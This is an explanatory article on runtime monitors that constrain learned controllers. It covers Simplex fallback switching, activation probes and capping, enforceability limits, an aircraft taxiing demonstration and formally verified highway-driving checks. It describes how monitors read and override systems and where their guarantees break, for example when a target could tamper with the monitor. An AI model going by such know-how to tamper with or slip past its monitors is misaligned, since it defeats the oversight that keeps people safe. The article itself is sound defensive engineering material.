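# Runtime safety monitors that constrain the learned systems they watch

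## What a constraining monitor is and how it changes a system

A constraining monitor, or monitor for short, is a mechanism that observes a running system and can change what that system does. Engineers use one when they cannot fully check a system's behaviour beforehand, especially if the system is learned. A neural network may drive a car well in every test, but nobody can confirm by inspecting its millions of parameters that it will keep doing so. Engineers therefore leave the network unchanged and add a much simpler monitor that they can check.

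A monitor's *target* is the learned system it watches and constrains. The term comes from computer security, where Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) used it for whatever a monitor follows step by step, from a single process to an entire system. A *component* is any part of the target that one can read or change separately, such as a controller, an action output or part of a network's internal activity. Firewalls and operating systems contained monitors long before people worried about neural networks, and each field has its own name for them. Security researchers call them enforcers, control engineers call them run time assurance or safety filters, and reinforcement learning researchers call them shields, which block or replace a learning agent's unsafe actions.

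### Alarms and constraints

Many monitors only raise alarms. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) surveys a family of these for networks that interpret camera and lidar data. Each monitor runs beside the network without modifying it and sends an alert when something looks wrong, leaving the response to whoever receives the alert.

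*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a May 2016 incident involving both alarms and a constraining monitor. A student pilot in an F-16 passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic voice called "altitude, altitude" and then "pull up". The instructor, flying nearby, radioed three times for the student to recover. These warnings were correct but had no effect, because they could reach the controls only through the unconscious pilot. Then the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The watched system here was a person rather than a network, but a monitor that constrains a network likewise has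 its own connection to the controls.

### Where a monitor reads and where it acts

A monitor takes its information at the *reading point* and makes its change at the *acting point*, which may be a different place.

Schotschneider and colleagues divide the points where a monitor can read a neural network into inputs, internal activations and outputs. Checks on inputs catch obvious anomalies but are less effective on subtler problems such as rare environmental conditions. Activations give more insight into why a network is going wrong, but monitoring them often takes a lot of computation. One method in the survey records the range of values each neuron in a hidden layer takes during training, then flags an input if any neuron's value falls outside its range. Checks on outputs are the easiest to add because they need no access to the network's internals, but networks often give wrong answers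 with high confidence on unfamiliar inputs.

A monitor on a vehicle can also read the vehicle's state, such as its position, speed and distance to the ground. Hobbs and colleagues stress that if the monitor needs only this state and the proposed command, engineers can replace the controller without verifying the monitor again, because it doesn't matter how the controller arrived at the command. However, such a monitor cannot detect any sign of a bad decision until the controller has turned it into a command.

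A monitor can intervene by changing a single action, transferring authority from one controller to another, or changing activations inside the network. Everyday devices have rough equivalents, where heat or pressure inside a machine corresponds to activity inside a network.

| Reading point | Acting point | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Surrounding state | A controller's authority | A driving instructor watches the road and takes over with a second brake pedal |
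| Surrounding state and proposed action | The action | A lift keeps its doors shut between floors, whatever button a passenger presses |
| Activations | The action | A cut-out senses heat in a motor's windings and switches the motor off |
| Activations | Activations | A boiler's relief valve lets out steam until the pressure is back in range |

The driving instructor's arrangement has a standard engineering version, the Simplex architecture, which switches from an unverified controller to a simpler fallback controller.

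### Soundness and transparency

In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker set two requirements for anything that enforces a rule. It must be *sound*, meaning that everything it lets through obeys the rule, and *transparent*, meaning that it preserves the meaning of any run that already obeys the rule. Each requirement is trivial to meet alone, since a monitor that switches the target off at once is sound and one that never does anything is transparent.

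Transparency in this sense covers only the good runs and doesn't specify how a monitor should repair a bad one. Control engineers usually require more than this. In the design Hobbs and colleagues describe, the executed command should be as close to the controller's original command as safety allows.

The developers of Auto GCAS put transparency ahead of soundness. Their requirements, in order of precedence, were to do no harm, not to interfere, and only then to prevent collisions. One pilot indicated that a single false "fly-up", an automatic climb with no collision coming, would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, leaving them unprotected. So in 1995 researchers had pilots fly at the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, they decided that an automatic recovery did not count as a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

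To be sound in a physical system, a monitor has to act before anything has gone wrong. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit the wall, but it can no longer avoid it. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the states that satisfy the constraint now from the smaller set of states from which the system can keep satisfying it. For a car with distance *d* to the wall, closing speed *v* and a maximum braking rate of 1 (in matching units), the stopping distance is *v*²/2, so the car is safe only if *v*² ≤ 2*d*. At a distance of 8, a car moving at a speed of 4 can just stop in time, while one moving at 5 will certainly hit the wall. In *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) similarly object that much of the work on enforcement intervenes only when the run would start to break the rule, which may be too late for a learning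 system in a physical environment.

### Rules that no monitor can enforce

Even a perfect monitor cannot enforce some rules. Schneider argues that this is because a monitor can observe only the steps of one run up to the present. It cannot enforce rules against information leaks, because whether one value reveals another depends on what the values would have been in other runs. It also cannot allow a violation on the assumption that later steps will correct it, because the target might stop first. And a violation must be detectable after some finite number of steps, or there would be no moment at which to act. The rules that meet these conditions are *safety properties*, rules of the form "nothing bad happens".

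"Send no message after reading a file" is a safety property. The monitor needs to record only whether the target has read a file yet, and if it has, the monitor blocks every attempt to send. "A customer who pays gets the service" is not a safety property, because at every moment the service might still come. A monitor can block the seller from doing anything else after taking the money, but the seller can still do nothing. Similarly, a monitor may be able to keep a learned driver off the pavement, but it can't get the driver to the destination by blocking bad actions.

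Adding a deadline, as in "serve the customer within three seconds", turns a requirement into a safety property, but a monitor may still be unable to enforce it because it cannot stop time from passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) builds a general account of enforcement on this point by separating the actions a monitor can control from those it can only observe. A monitor that can only halt the system can enforce "no login for three time units after a failure", because it controls logins. It cannot enforce "deliver within three time units of a request", because a tick of the clock breaks that rule, and the monitor can only observe ticks.

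Giving a monitor more ways to intervene helps, up to a point. Schneider thought it made no material difference whether a monitor halts the target or replaces a bad step with an acceptable one. Ligatti and colleagues proved that monitors which can suppress and insert actions enforce strictly more than safety properties. The two claims are compatible because the extra power comes mostly from delay. The monitor holds back a series of actions while making it appear to the target that they have gone through, then releases them once the series turns out to be legal, much as a database does with a transaction. This fails for actions that must reach the outside world to have their effect. A monitor cannot hold back an email until it sees the reply, because there is no reply until the email is sent. It also cannot delay a steering command for two seconds, so the extra power is mostly unavailable for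 vehicles and robots.

All of these results assume that the target cannot tamper with the monitor. Schneider says this requires that the monitor receives a correct and complete account of the target's steps, and that the target cannot write to the monitor's memory.

### What a monitor does to cause and effect

A *structural causal model* is a set of equations that state how each variable depends on its direct causes. *Causal Models* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) uses the example of a gas grill, with equations such as Flame = Gas level × Igniter. An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. If someone pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match, the flame no longer depends on the igniter. The model represents this by replacing the equation for Flame with a fixed value and leaving the other equations unchanged.

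A monitored system needs only four variables. Let a toy car stand on a track of squares that ends in a wall.

- *S*, the state, is the number of free squares between the car and the wall.
- *A*, the proposed action, is how many squares the target wants to move forward, from 0 to 3.
- *E* is the executed action.
- *Y*, the outcome, is *S* − *E*, the number of free squares left. Zero or less means a crash.

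The target produces *A* from *S* in whatever way it has learned. Without a monitor, *E* = *A*. With one, *E* equals *A* if the rule permits *A* in state *S*, and otherwise equals a fallback *F*(*S*). Say the rule permits any move that leaves at least one free square, and the fallback is to stay put, so *F*(*S*) = 0. Starting from *S* = 2:

| Proposed *A* | *Y* without monitor | Executed *E* with monitor | *Y* with monitor |
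|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 (crash) | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | −1 (crash) | 0 | 2 |

Moves of 2 and 3 used to have different outcomes and now have the same one. When a proposal falls outside the rule, *E* is *F*(*S*), so the outcome depends only on the state. The monitor has removed *A*'s influence on *Y* only in that region. A proposal of 1 still leads to a different outcome from a proposal of 0 or 3.

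*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes hard interventions, which fix a variable at a constant, from soft ones, which give it a new equation. It adds a more general kind, the *interventional*, which makes a new equation out of the old one. Installing a monitor fits this kind best, because the monitor lets the existing process produce an action and alters the result only where the rule forbids it.

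When the monitor fires, its effect resembles an intervention that sets *E*. An intervention in the usual sense comes from outside the system, independently of the other variables, but here *S* and *A* trigger it. The monitor overrides the target on steps where it was already choosing badly, so comparing those steps with the others in the monitor's record is nothing like a randomised trial.

Now suppose the monitor never fires. From *S* = 2 the target proposes 1, *E* is 1 and *Y* is 1, as they would be without a monitor. If every step of a run is like this, the run is the same as an unmonitored one, provided the monitor's presence doesn't affect how the target picks its actions. The monitor still changes what would have happened if the target had proposed other actions. If it had proposed 3, the unmonitored car would have hit the wall, while the monitored car would have stayed where it was.

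Philosophers call this structure preemption. In a standard example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), two assassins aim at a dictator. One fires, and the other, seeing this, does not. The death does not depend on the first assassin's shot, since the second would have fired if the first had not. An idle monitor is like the second assassin. The target's good choice caused the safe outcome, but a bad choice would have ended safely too. A log with no overrides is no evidence that the monitor works, because the log would look the same with the monitor unplugged. Testing the monitor requires giving it proposals that the rule forbids.

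### Activations, layers and directions

A neural network is made of *layers*, each of which takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, and passes a new list to the next layer. Each number in the list is the output of one artificial neuron. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2025) describes this process as a series of transformations spread over many of these units. The numbers computed along the way are the network's *activations*. A large language model computes thousands of them per layer for every word or piece of a word. The weights stay the same for every input but the activations change, so the activations are where to look for what the network is doing at a given moment.

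If a layer has two neurons with activations 3 and 1, one can plot them as the point (3, 1). A *direction* is a fixed mix of neurons, say 0.6 of the first and 0.8 of the second, and the activity along it is the weighted sum 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. Adding twice the direction to the activations changes them to (4.2, 2.6). This raises the activity along the direction by exactly 2, to 4.6, and leaves the activity at right angles to it unchanged. The same arithmetic applies to thousands of neurons. A *probe* is a small classifier that uses activations, often the activity along a direction like this one, to estimate whether some property is present. *Steering* means changing the activations while the network is in use, usually by adding a vector.

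Researchers study directions because a concept may not have its own neuron. According to *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025), interpretability research has converged on representations spread over many neurons, with much of the attention on linear subspaces (directions and combinations of them). But the case against single neurons may have been overstated. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a language model's workings as sparsely as sparse autoencoders, which researchers had adopted because neurons seemed too hard to interpret. The builders of a monitor still have to show that the unit it reads, whether a neuron or a direction, tracks the property they care about.

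Equations like the toy car's can also describe the inside of a network. Geiger and colleagues treat the network as a causal model with activations as variables, and they note that one can measure and set each of these variables exactly, unlike those of the weather or an economy. Fixing the value of one neuron is an ordinary hard intervention. A direction overlaps many neurons, so a change along it has to alter part of what each neuron carries and keep the rest. Interventionals can describe such a change. *Activation capping*, a method from *The Assistant Axis* (2026), has the same if-then form as the equation for *E*. If activity along a chosen direction is below a set minimum, the method raises it to that minimum, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

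## An aircraft taxiing network with a fallback controller

When an aircraft taxis between gate and runway, the pilot's main task is to keep it near the painted centreline. Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, used a neural network for this task in a demonstration for DARPA, the US military's research agency. Its partners were Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota, and Boeing supplied the taxiing system. The network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline using camera images, and this estimate guides the steering. The team added monitors that can slow or stop the aircraft.

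### Why aviation's usual rules do not fit

Developers of airborne software normally follow the DO-178C standard, which requires them to show that the software implements its requirements "and nothing else", as Cofer put it in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020). They write tests from the requirements and record which code the tests execute. They must account for any code that no test reaches, because it might do something the requirements don't call for.

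This check reveals almost nothing about a neural network. The program that runs a network mostly multiplies and adds numbers in a loop, so one test image exercises nearly all of its code. The network's output for an image depends on its weights, and nobody can match a weight to a requirement.

The standards organisation ASTM took a different approach in F3269, first issued in 2017 as *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft*. It allows for the possibility that a complex function may behave unexpectedly, and calls for evidence that the system around it still keeps flight behaviour acceptably safe. Cofer adds that if the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts the monitors, a manufacturer could keep improving the network without recertifying the whole vehicle.

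### Four monitors and three commands

Three of the demonstration's monitors estimate the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline without using the network:

- The GPS monitor adds up GPS velocity readings over time. The team preferred this estimate when it was available.
- The computer vision monitor finds the painted line with conventional edge and pattern detection. It takes over if GPS is missing or has the larger error, and it also corrects the GPS monitor's position.
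- The inertial monitor adds up acceleration readings, starting from the best estimate of the other two. It is a last resort because its errors grow quickly. A constant error of 0.01 m/s² puts the estimate off by half a metre after ten seconds and by 18 metres after a minute.

A selector continually picks the monitor with the highest estimated confidence. The monitors are diverse but not fully independent, because a bad estimate from the vision monitor can shift the GPS monitor's position or give the inertial monitor a wrong starting point.

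The fourth monitor checks whether the network's current input resembles its training data. The system uses the result to decide whether the aircraft can resume after a temporary slowdown or halt.

A contingency manager uses the selected estimate to choose one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. It considers both the aircraft's current position and where it would end up if it stopped. The manager can slow the aircraft instead of halting it because stopping on a runway is itself undesirable, and the team required the system to avoid unnecessary stops as well as stay on the pavement. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives both the network's estimate and the monitor's time to improve.

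The monitor uses these commands to control the aircraft's speed without correcting its steering. Controlling the speed limits how far a steering error can carry the aircraft before it stops.

The team generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with a proof that the code is correct. The proof covers the decision logic but not the accuracy of the position estimates that feed it.

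To test the system, the team deliberately introduced a defect by training a network only on morning images. They ran it at four in the afternoon, first without the monitors and then with them. In another run, they used a network trained on afternoon images to taxi at noon. Cofer reports that the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. These runs show that the mechanism works, but they are too few to measure its coverage, the share of dangerous failures it prevents. The defect also favoured the monitors, since a change in light doesn't affect GPS.

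Cofer also asks whether engineers can always find monitors and a fallback that are easier to verify than the network. Taxiing suits this approach because there are other ways to measure the same distance and the aircraft can stop, while an aircraft in flight has no fallback that simple.

### Where the standards stand in 2026

As of December 2026, aviation has a published standard for bounding the behavior of a learned component but not yet one for developing such a component. The published standard is ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*. The 2021 edition is current and appears in ASTM's 2026 book of standards. It is no longer limited to unmanned aircraft, and it presents run-time assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance.

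SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE are writing the development standard through a joint committee formed in 2019. According to their presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue will cover only supervised learning that finishes before deployment. It will also go no higher than level C on aviation's scale of software criticality, which runs from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure would have no effect on safety. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026 and an analysis of reinforcement learning due in June 2027.

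The FAA and its European Union counterpart, EASA, have also published guidance, but only as concept papers and roadmaps. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) read this guidance and the draft SAE/EUROCAE standard as converging on one pattern, in which an independent monitor checks the learned component and a human keeps oversight. That reading fits F3269 better than it fits the SAE/EUROCAE draft, which concentrates on how developers specify, train and check a model. EASA is still working out its requirements, partly through trials. In *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*, Warwick describes a joint project in which Boeing demonstrated an experimental automated taxiing system on a Cessna Caravan.

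### Simplex and the moment to switch

The taxiing demonstration uses a variant of the Simplex architecture. In Simplex, a decision module transfers control from the unverified *advanced controller* to the trusted *fallback controller* when a *switching condition* holds. The design is more than two decades old and still in favour. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes it as the runtime layer for vehicles and robots that use large pretrained models.

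*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) defines the recoverable region as the set of states from which the fallback can keep the system safe. The decision module must switch to the fallback before the advanced controller takes the system out of this region.

Suppose a vehicle is heading for a wall at 15 m/s. It can accelerate at up to 2 m/s², the fallback brakes at 5 m/s², and the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds. If the monitor leaves the advanced controller in charge now, it can't intervene until the next check, so it has to assume the worst until then:

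1. At full acceleration, the vehicle travels 15 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 1.51 m before the next check.
2. Its speed is then 15 + 2 × 0.1 = 15.2 m/s.
3. Stopping from that speed takes 15.2² / (2 × 5) = 23.10 m.

The total is 24.61 m, so the monitor must switch if the gap is at or below about 24.6 m. In general, for speed *v*, maximum acceleration *a*, braking rate *b* and check interval *T*, it must switch if

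gap ≤ *vT* + ½*aT*² + (*v* + *aT*)² / (2*b*).

A simpler rule would compare the gap with the current stopping distance, 15² / 10 = 22.5 m. If the gap were 23 m, the monitor would leave the advanced controller in charge. By the next check the vehicle could be 21.49 m from the wall at 15.2 m/s, and it would hit the wall at about 4 m/s even under full braking.

The less often the monitor checks, the earlier it has to switch:

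| Check interval | Gap at which the monitor must switch |
|---|---|
| Continuous | 22.5 m |
| 0.1 s | 24.6 m |
| 0.5 s | 33.4 m |
| 1 s | 44.9 m |

This calculation uses only the vehicle's state and assumes the worst possible command. Phan and colleagues also describe a monitor that simulates the controller's proposed command. If that command is to hold a steady 15 m/s, the vehicle needs 1.5 + 22.5 = 24.0 m, so the monitor can wait slightly longer before switching. Most systems are too complicated for a formula like this. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) derives switching conditions automatically from a mathematical proof of safety. In its tests on a small power grid, control switched only shortly before a violation became unavoidable.

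Unlike the toy car's monitor, which replaced a bad move and then let the target propose the next one, Simplex keeps a record of which controller is in charge. The executed action depends partly on that record, so a single bad proposal can remove the target's influence over many later steps. In the original design, the advanced controller stayed disabled until someone re-enabled it by hand.

### When no trusted fallback exists

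Simplex requires a proof that the fallback controller is safe, rather than the advanced one, but proving this can be hard too. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that doesn't need such a proof in advance. The fallback can be any program, even a faulty one, because the decision module checks each of the fallback's plans before relying on it.

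The decision module always stores one plan that it has already found to be safe. At each step, the advanced controller proposes a command, and the fallback controller completes the plan by adding the commands that follow. The decision module then simulates this new plan. If the new plan stays safe indefinitely, the module stores it in place of the old one and executes its first command. If not, or if the check takes too long, the module executes the next command of the stored plan.

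The same vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s, 24.7 m from the wall. The advanced controller proposes to accelerate, and the fallback completes the plan as "accelerate for 0.1 seconds, then brake to a stop". This plan needs 24.61 m, so the decision module accepts it. After those 0.1 seconds, the vehicle is 23.19 m from the wall and moving at 15.2 m/s. The advanced controller proposes to accelerate again, but the new plan would need 25.25 m. The module rejects it and follows the rest of the stored plan, braking the vehicle to a stop about nine centimetres from the wall.

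The system is provably safe because it starts with a safe plan and the decision module only replaces that plan with another safe one. Every executed command therefore comes from a safe plan, whatever the two controllers do. Transparency, which means not overriding a good controller, requires three more conditions. The advanced controller's commands must all be recoverable, the fallback must find a safe continuation whenever one exists, and the decision module must accept every safe plan.

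Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated F-16s that start on a circle and fly towards its centre. The fallback used neural networks from a collision avoidance system whose designers had mainly analysed encounters between two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them come within 175 feet of each other, and under 500 feet counts as a near mid-air collision. With Black-Box Simplex and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. Both versions kept four aircraft safely apart. The closest approach was 5,342 feet with the networks alone and 1,600 feet with Black-Box Simplex, which therefore diverted the aircraft less from their routes.

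This guarantee depends on the model that the decision module uses for its simulations. The F-16 tests used the same model to simulate the aircraft, so they could not reveal the effects of errors in the model. If the checks repeatedly run out of time, the system stays safe but keeps following old plans and makes no progress on its task.

### Returning control and retraining the network

If the fallback keeps control permanently, one mistake by the network can end the mission. The monitor can safely return control whenever the switching condition doesn't hold, but if it uses only this test, it may take control away again one step later. Phan and colleagues therefore use a stricter test for returning control. They tried it on a simulated rover that drives to a target among obstacles at up to 0.8 m/s. At top speed, the fallback takes over if the next step would bring the rover within 0.41 m of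 an obstacle. The network regains control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away, which guarantees that the network runs for several steps before the monitor can switch again.

They also retrain the network while the fallback is in control. The network continues to propose actions, which the system simulates for one step instead of executing. An action that would have triggered the monitor receives a large penalty, and other actions receive a reward based on performance. The monitor switched to the fallback in 456 of 10,000 runs with the rover, which gave about 71,000 training updates. Phan and colleagues then ran the network without the fallback from 1,000 starting points. It proposed an unrecoverable action in 8 runs, down from 100 before retraining, and reached the target in 970, up from 865. Three million more steps of ordinary training helped less, probably because the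 retraining concentrated on situations where the network had gone wrong. The obstacles were in the same places throughout, so these figures do not measure performance in a new environment.

How the network is trained after an override greatly affects whether it keeps proposing unrecoverable actions. In an experiment with a balancing pendulum, Phan and colleagues compared two methods. One trained the network on the fallback's action in place of each unrecoverable action. The other trained it on its own rejected action, with a penalty. After a million training steps, the networks trained on replacements proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs, while the penalised networks did so in none. A network that receives only corrected examples gets no direct evidence that its own choices were bad.

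Retraining doesn't weaken the Simplex guarantee, because that guarantee never depended on the network. But it may change which dangerous failures remain, and therefore how many of them an imperfect monitor would catch. Retraining also conflicts with the SAE/EUROCAE draft, which excludes components that continue to learn after deployment.

### Switching back and forth

Once control can return to the network, the two controllers may alternate rapidly. This can be dangerous even if each controller is stable alone. Suppose either controller shrinks the aircraft's deviation from its path by 20% per second, but each handover can double it. With a handover every second, the deviation can grow by a factor of 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 each time. If each controller runs for at least four seconds, the factor is at most 2 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.82, so the deviation shrinks.

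Control engineers call this waiting period a *minimum dwell time*. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026) calculates dwell times for linear systems whose dynamics the controller is still learning, and bounds the number of steps the fallback spends in control. A dwell time can safely delay the return to the network, but if it also delays the switch to the fallback, the switching condition has to trigger early enough to keep the vehicle safe during the wait.

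*Dynamic Simplex* (Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2023) uses different methods for switching to the fallback controller and switching back. Its system drives a simulated car with a neural network and uses a more cautious autopilot as the fallback. It decides whether to leave the network by quickly comparing the two controllers' expected speed and collision risk. The decision to return takes longer because the system simulates many possible futures, including changes in weather and traffic. It also subtracts a penalty that grows with the number of earlier switches. This penalty applies only to the return, so it never discourages a switch to the fallback.

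Each arrangement ran 30 times on each of four tracks. The network alone never finished track 1, and neither the autopilot alone nor ordinary one-way Simplex ever finished track 2. The two-way system with planning failed to finish just one of its 120 runs. A simpler two-way system without planning failed three times and returned control more often, for example 4.5 times per run on track 1, compared with 2.4 with planning.

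The results on track 2 show how much Simplex relies on a good fallback. Luo and colleagues had no proof that the autopilot was safe, and switching to it permanently gave no protection where it drove badly. Their own system estimates collision risk with a neural network trained on past simulations, so its better record in experiments does not guarantee safety.

### Safe regions that depend on context

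The 24.6 m in the earlier example assumes that the brakes deliver 5 m/s². On a wet road they might deliver only 4 m/s², and the monitor would have to switch at 30.4 m. If it can't detect whether the road is wet, it must always use the larger figure, which takes control from the network almost six metres too early on a dry road.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, address this problem for a delivery robot that must stay within one metre of its path. The context is the path's curvature, which they divide into narrow ranges. For each range, they calculate in advance a safe region, the set of positions and headings from which the fallback can recover. While the robot drives, the monitor estimates which curvatures lie ahead and requires the robot to be in the safe region for each of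 those, ignoring the rest.

They also use two fallback controllers. One drives at 1 m/s and can recover from a wider set of states, while the other drives at 1.5 m/s and usually recovers sooner. The learned controller stays in charge as long as its action would lead to a state from which either fallback could recover. During a recovery, the slower fallback can hand over to the faster one. The monitor returns control to the learned controller once the robot is well inside a smaller region around the path, rather than after a fixed dwell time. The advance calculations took about 100 minutes per fallback, but each check on the robot took 0.03 milliseconds on average and about 4 milliseconds at worst, out of a 50-millisecond control cycle.

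In an idealised simulation, looking one control cycle ahead was enough. The researchers reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds in each of 4,000 runs, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 m. With the same setting, the physical robot strayed by as much as 11.4 m. The model behind the safe regions leaves out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. Looking half a second ahead prevented most violations, and looking three quarters of a second ahead prevented all of them, with a maximum deviation of 0.68 m.

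Jäger and colleagues found these margins by trial, so their proof covers the simplified model, and the evidence that the real robot is safe comes from the tests. In a final experiment, they used a neural network that had learned to drive by imitating a human operator. With a 0.6-second lookahead, the monitor kept the robot within 0.41 m of its path in three runs on an urban route, intervening briefly once per run on average.

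## A neural highway driver checked against a proved model

The proof for the delivery robot covered only a simplified model. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) separates the proof from the real system more clearly, using a neural network that drives a simulated car on a highway. The researchers first proved which accelerations are safe in a mathematical model, without reference to any particular network, and then checked the network's decisions against the proved rule.

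They wrote the proof in KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about systems where a computer makes decisions at separate moments while something moves continuously.

### Proving a set of choices safe

Prebet and colleagues introduce the method with a deliberately oversimplified car. Its position on a line is *p*, which must stay above zero. The controller sets the speed *v*, which takes effect instantly, and a negative speed moves the car towards zero. The controller chooses again at least once every *T* seconds.

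The rule permits any speed for which *p* + *Tv* > 0. A set of permitted choices like this is a *control envelope*. If *T* is 0.5 seconds and the car is at 10 m, the envelope contains every speed above −20 m/s. The proof that it is safe goes as follows:

1. The car starts with *p* > 0.
2. The controller picks any speed in the envelope. There is always at least one, because a speed of 0 qualifies.
3. Until the next choice, the car stays between *p* and *p* + *Tv*. Both are positive, so every position in between is too.
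4. At the next choice *p* is still positive, so steps 2 and 3 apply again, however long the trip lasts.

An *invariant* is a statement that stays true from one round to the next, like *p* > 0 here. The proof covers every controller that stays within the envelope, because it doesn't depend on how the controller picks a speed.

### Turning the proof into a check

ModelPlex is a method for deriving, from a proved envelope, a formula that a computer can evaluate at each decision. A plus sign marks a variable's value just after the controller has run, and *t* is a clock that times the interval until the next decision. For the example car, the formula is

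*p*⁺ = *p* and *p* + *Tv*⁺ > 0 and *t*⁺ = 0.

ModelPlex derives the formula by logical rules, which guarantee that if it is true, the envelope permits the step from the old values to the new ones. Suppose the car is at 4 m and *T* is still 0.5 seconds:

| New speed *v*⁺ | Stored position *p*⁺ | Clock *t*⁺ | *p* + *Tv*⁺ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 m/s | 4 m | 0 | 1 m | Passes |
| −10 m/s | 4 m | 0 | −1 m | Fails, because the car could pass zero |
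| −6 m/s | 5 m | 0 | 1 m | Fails, because the controller changed the position |
| −6 m/s | 4 m | 0.2 s | 1 m | Fails, because the clock did not restart |

The third row matters because a controller can only choose a speed. If its program also overwrites the stored position, the next check will start from a false value.

When a decision fails the check, the monitor substitutes a fallback from inside the envelope, such as a speed of 0. If an unverified network proposes the speeds, every executed speed has either passed the check or come from the fallback, so it is in the envelope. The proof covers every sequence of choices from the envelope, so its guarantee holds for this network without anyone examining the network's weights.

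### The highway rule

In the highway model, the network controls a car that follows another car in a single lane. The rule assumes that the car in front may brake as hard as it can at any moment, while the network's car may brake less hard than its maximum. Like the rule for the vehicle heading for a wall, it permits an acceleration only if the network's car will still have room to brake at the next decision.

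Suppose both cars are 5 m long and travel at 30 m/s, with up to one second between decisions. The car in front can brake at 8 m/s² and stop in 56.25 m. The network's car can count on only 5 m/s² and needs 90 m. Measured from the same point on each car, the distance between them must be more than:

| Network's choice | Required distance |
|---|---|
| Brake at 5 m/s² | 38.75 m |
| Hold speed | 68.75 m |
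| Accelerate at 3 m/s² | 89.15 m |

At 75 m, the network may brake or hold its speed but not accelerate. The proof excludes starting positions closer than 38.75 m, where a crash may be unavoidable. It covers any braking rates, speeds and reaction times within stated limits, and the reaction time and braking force can vary during the trip. A second proof covers a car approaching from behind, where the fallback is to accelerate.

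### What the checks found in the network

The networks supplied with the case study did not fit the model, because their "brake" action only lowered a target speed. If a car was travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, "brake" would lower the target to 15 m/s and the car would still speed up. Prebet and colleagues therefore trained a new network in the same simulator to brake, hold its speed or accelerate directly.

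They first tried to verify this network in advance, by searching the whole invariant region for inputs on which it would break the rule. In 3.6 hours, the search returned 14,917 regions of such inputs. Simulations that started from examples in these regions produced 538 crashes in the simulator's normal traffic and 3,593 when the car in front braked hard. Braking would have avoided all 538 crashes in normal traffic.

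The same formula can make this unsafe network usable. In 1,000 runs that started from recoverable states with a hard-braking car in front, the network crashed 99.6% of the time on its own and never with a monitor. The average reward also rose, from 5.44 to 16.47, because the crashes had lowered it so much.

Prebet and colleagues tried two kinds of monitor. When the network chooses a forbidden action, one substitutes the fallback, and the other, called Justified Speculative Control, executes the permitted action the network ranks highest. Both had the same average reward, but the second held the car's speed in 6.3% of steps and the first never did.

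The network's training included little hard braking because the simulated traffic rarely braked that way. For a second network, the researchers made surrounding cars start an emergency stop with 15% probability at each decision. This network had no crashes in 1,000 test runs with a braking car in front, but those runs had started outside the 11,059 regions where verification found that it broke the rule. Simulations from those regions produced 8,713 crashes with a braking car in front.

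### Three claims that need separate evidence

A proof that a monitored car is safe combines three claims:

1. The rule keeps the system safe in the model.
2. The monitor's code implements the rule.
3. The real system behaves as the model assumes.

Prebet and colleagues proved the first claim. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, show how to prove it for a whole family of designs. Working at NASA's Langley Research Center, they modelled drones with a Simplex monitor and treated the learned controller as a black box. They proved that such a system is always safe if three conditions hold:

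- The system starts in a safe state, and either the monitor's test permits the learned controller to run or the fallback can take over safely.
- The system stays safe between checks while the learned controller runs, and if the test then fails, the fallback can still take over safely.
- The fallback keeps the system safe after any such takeover.

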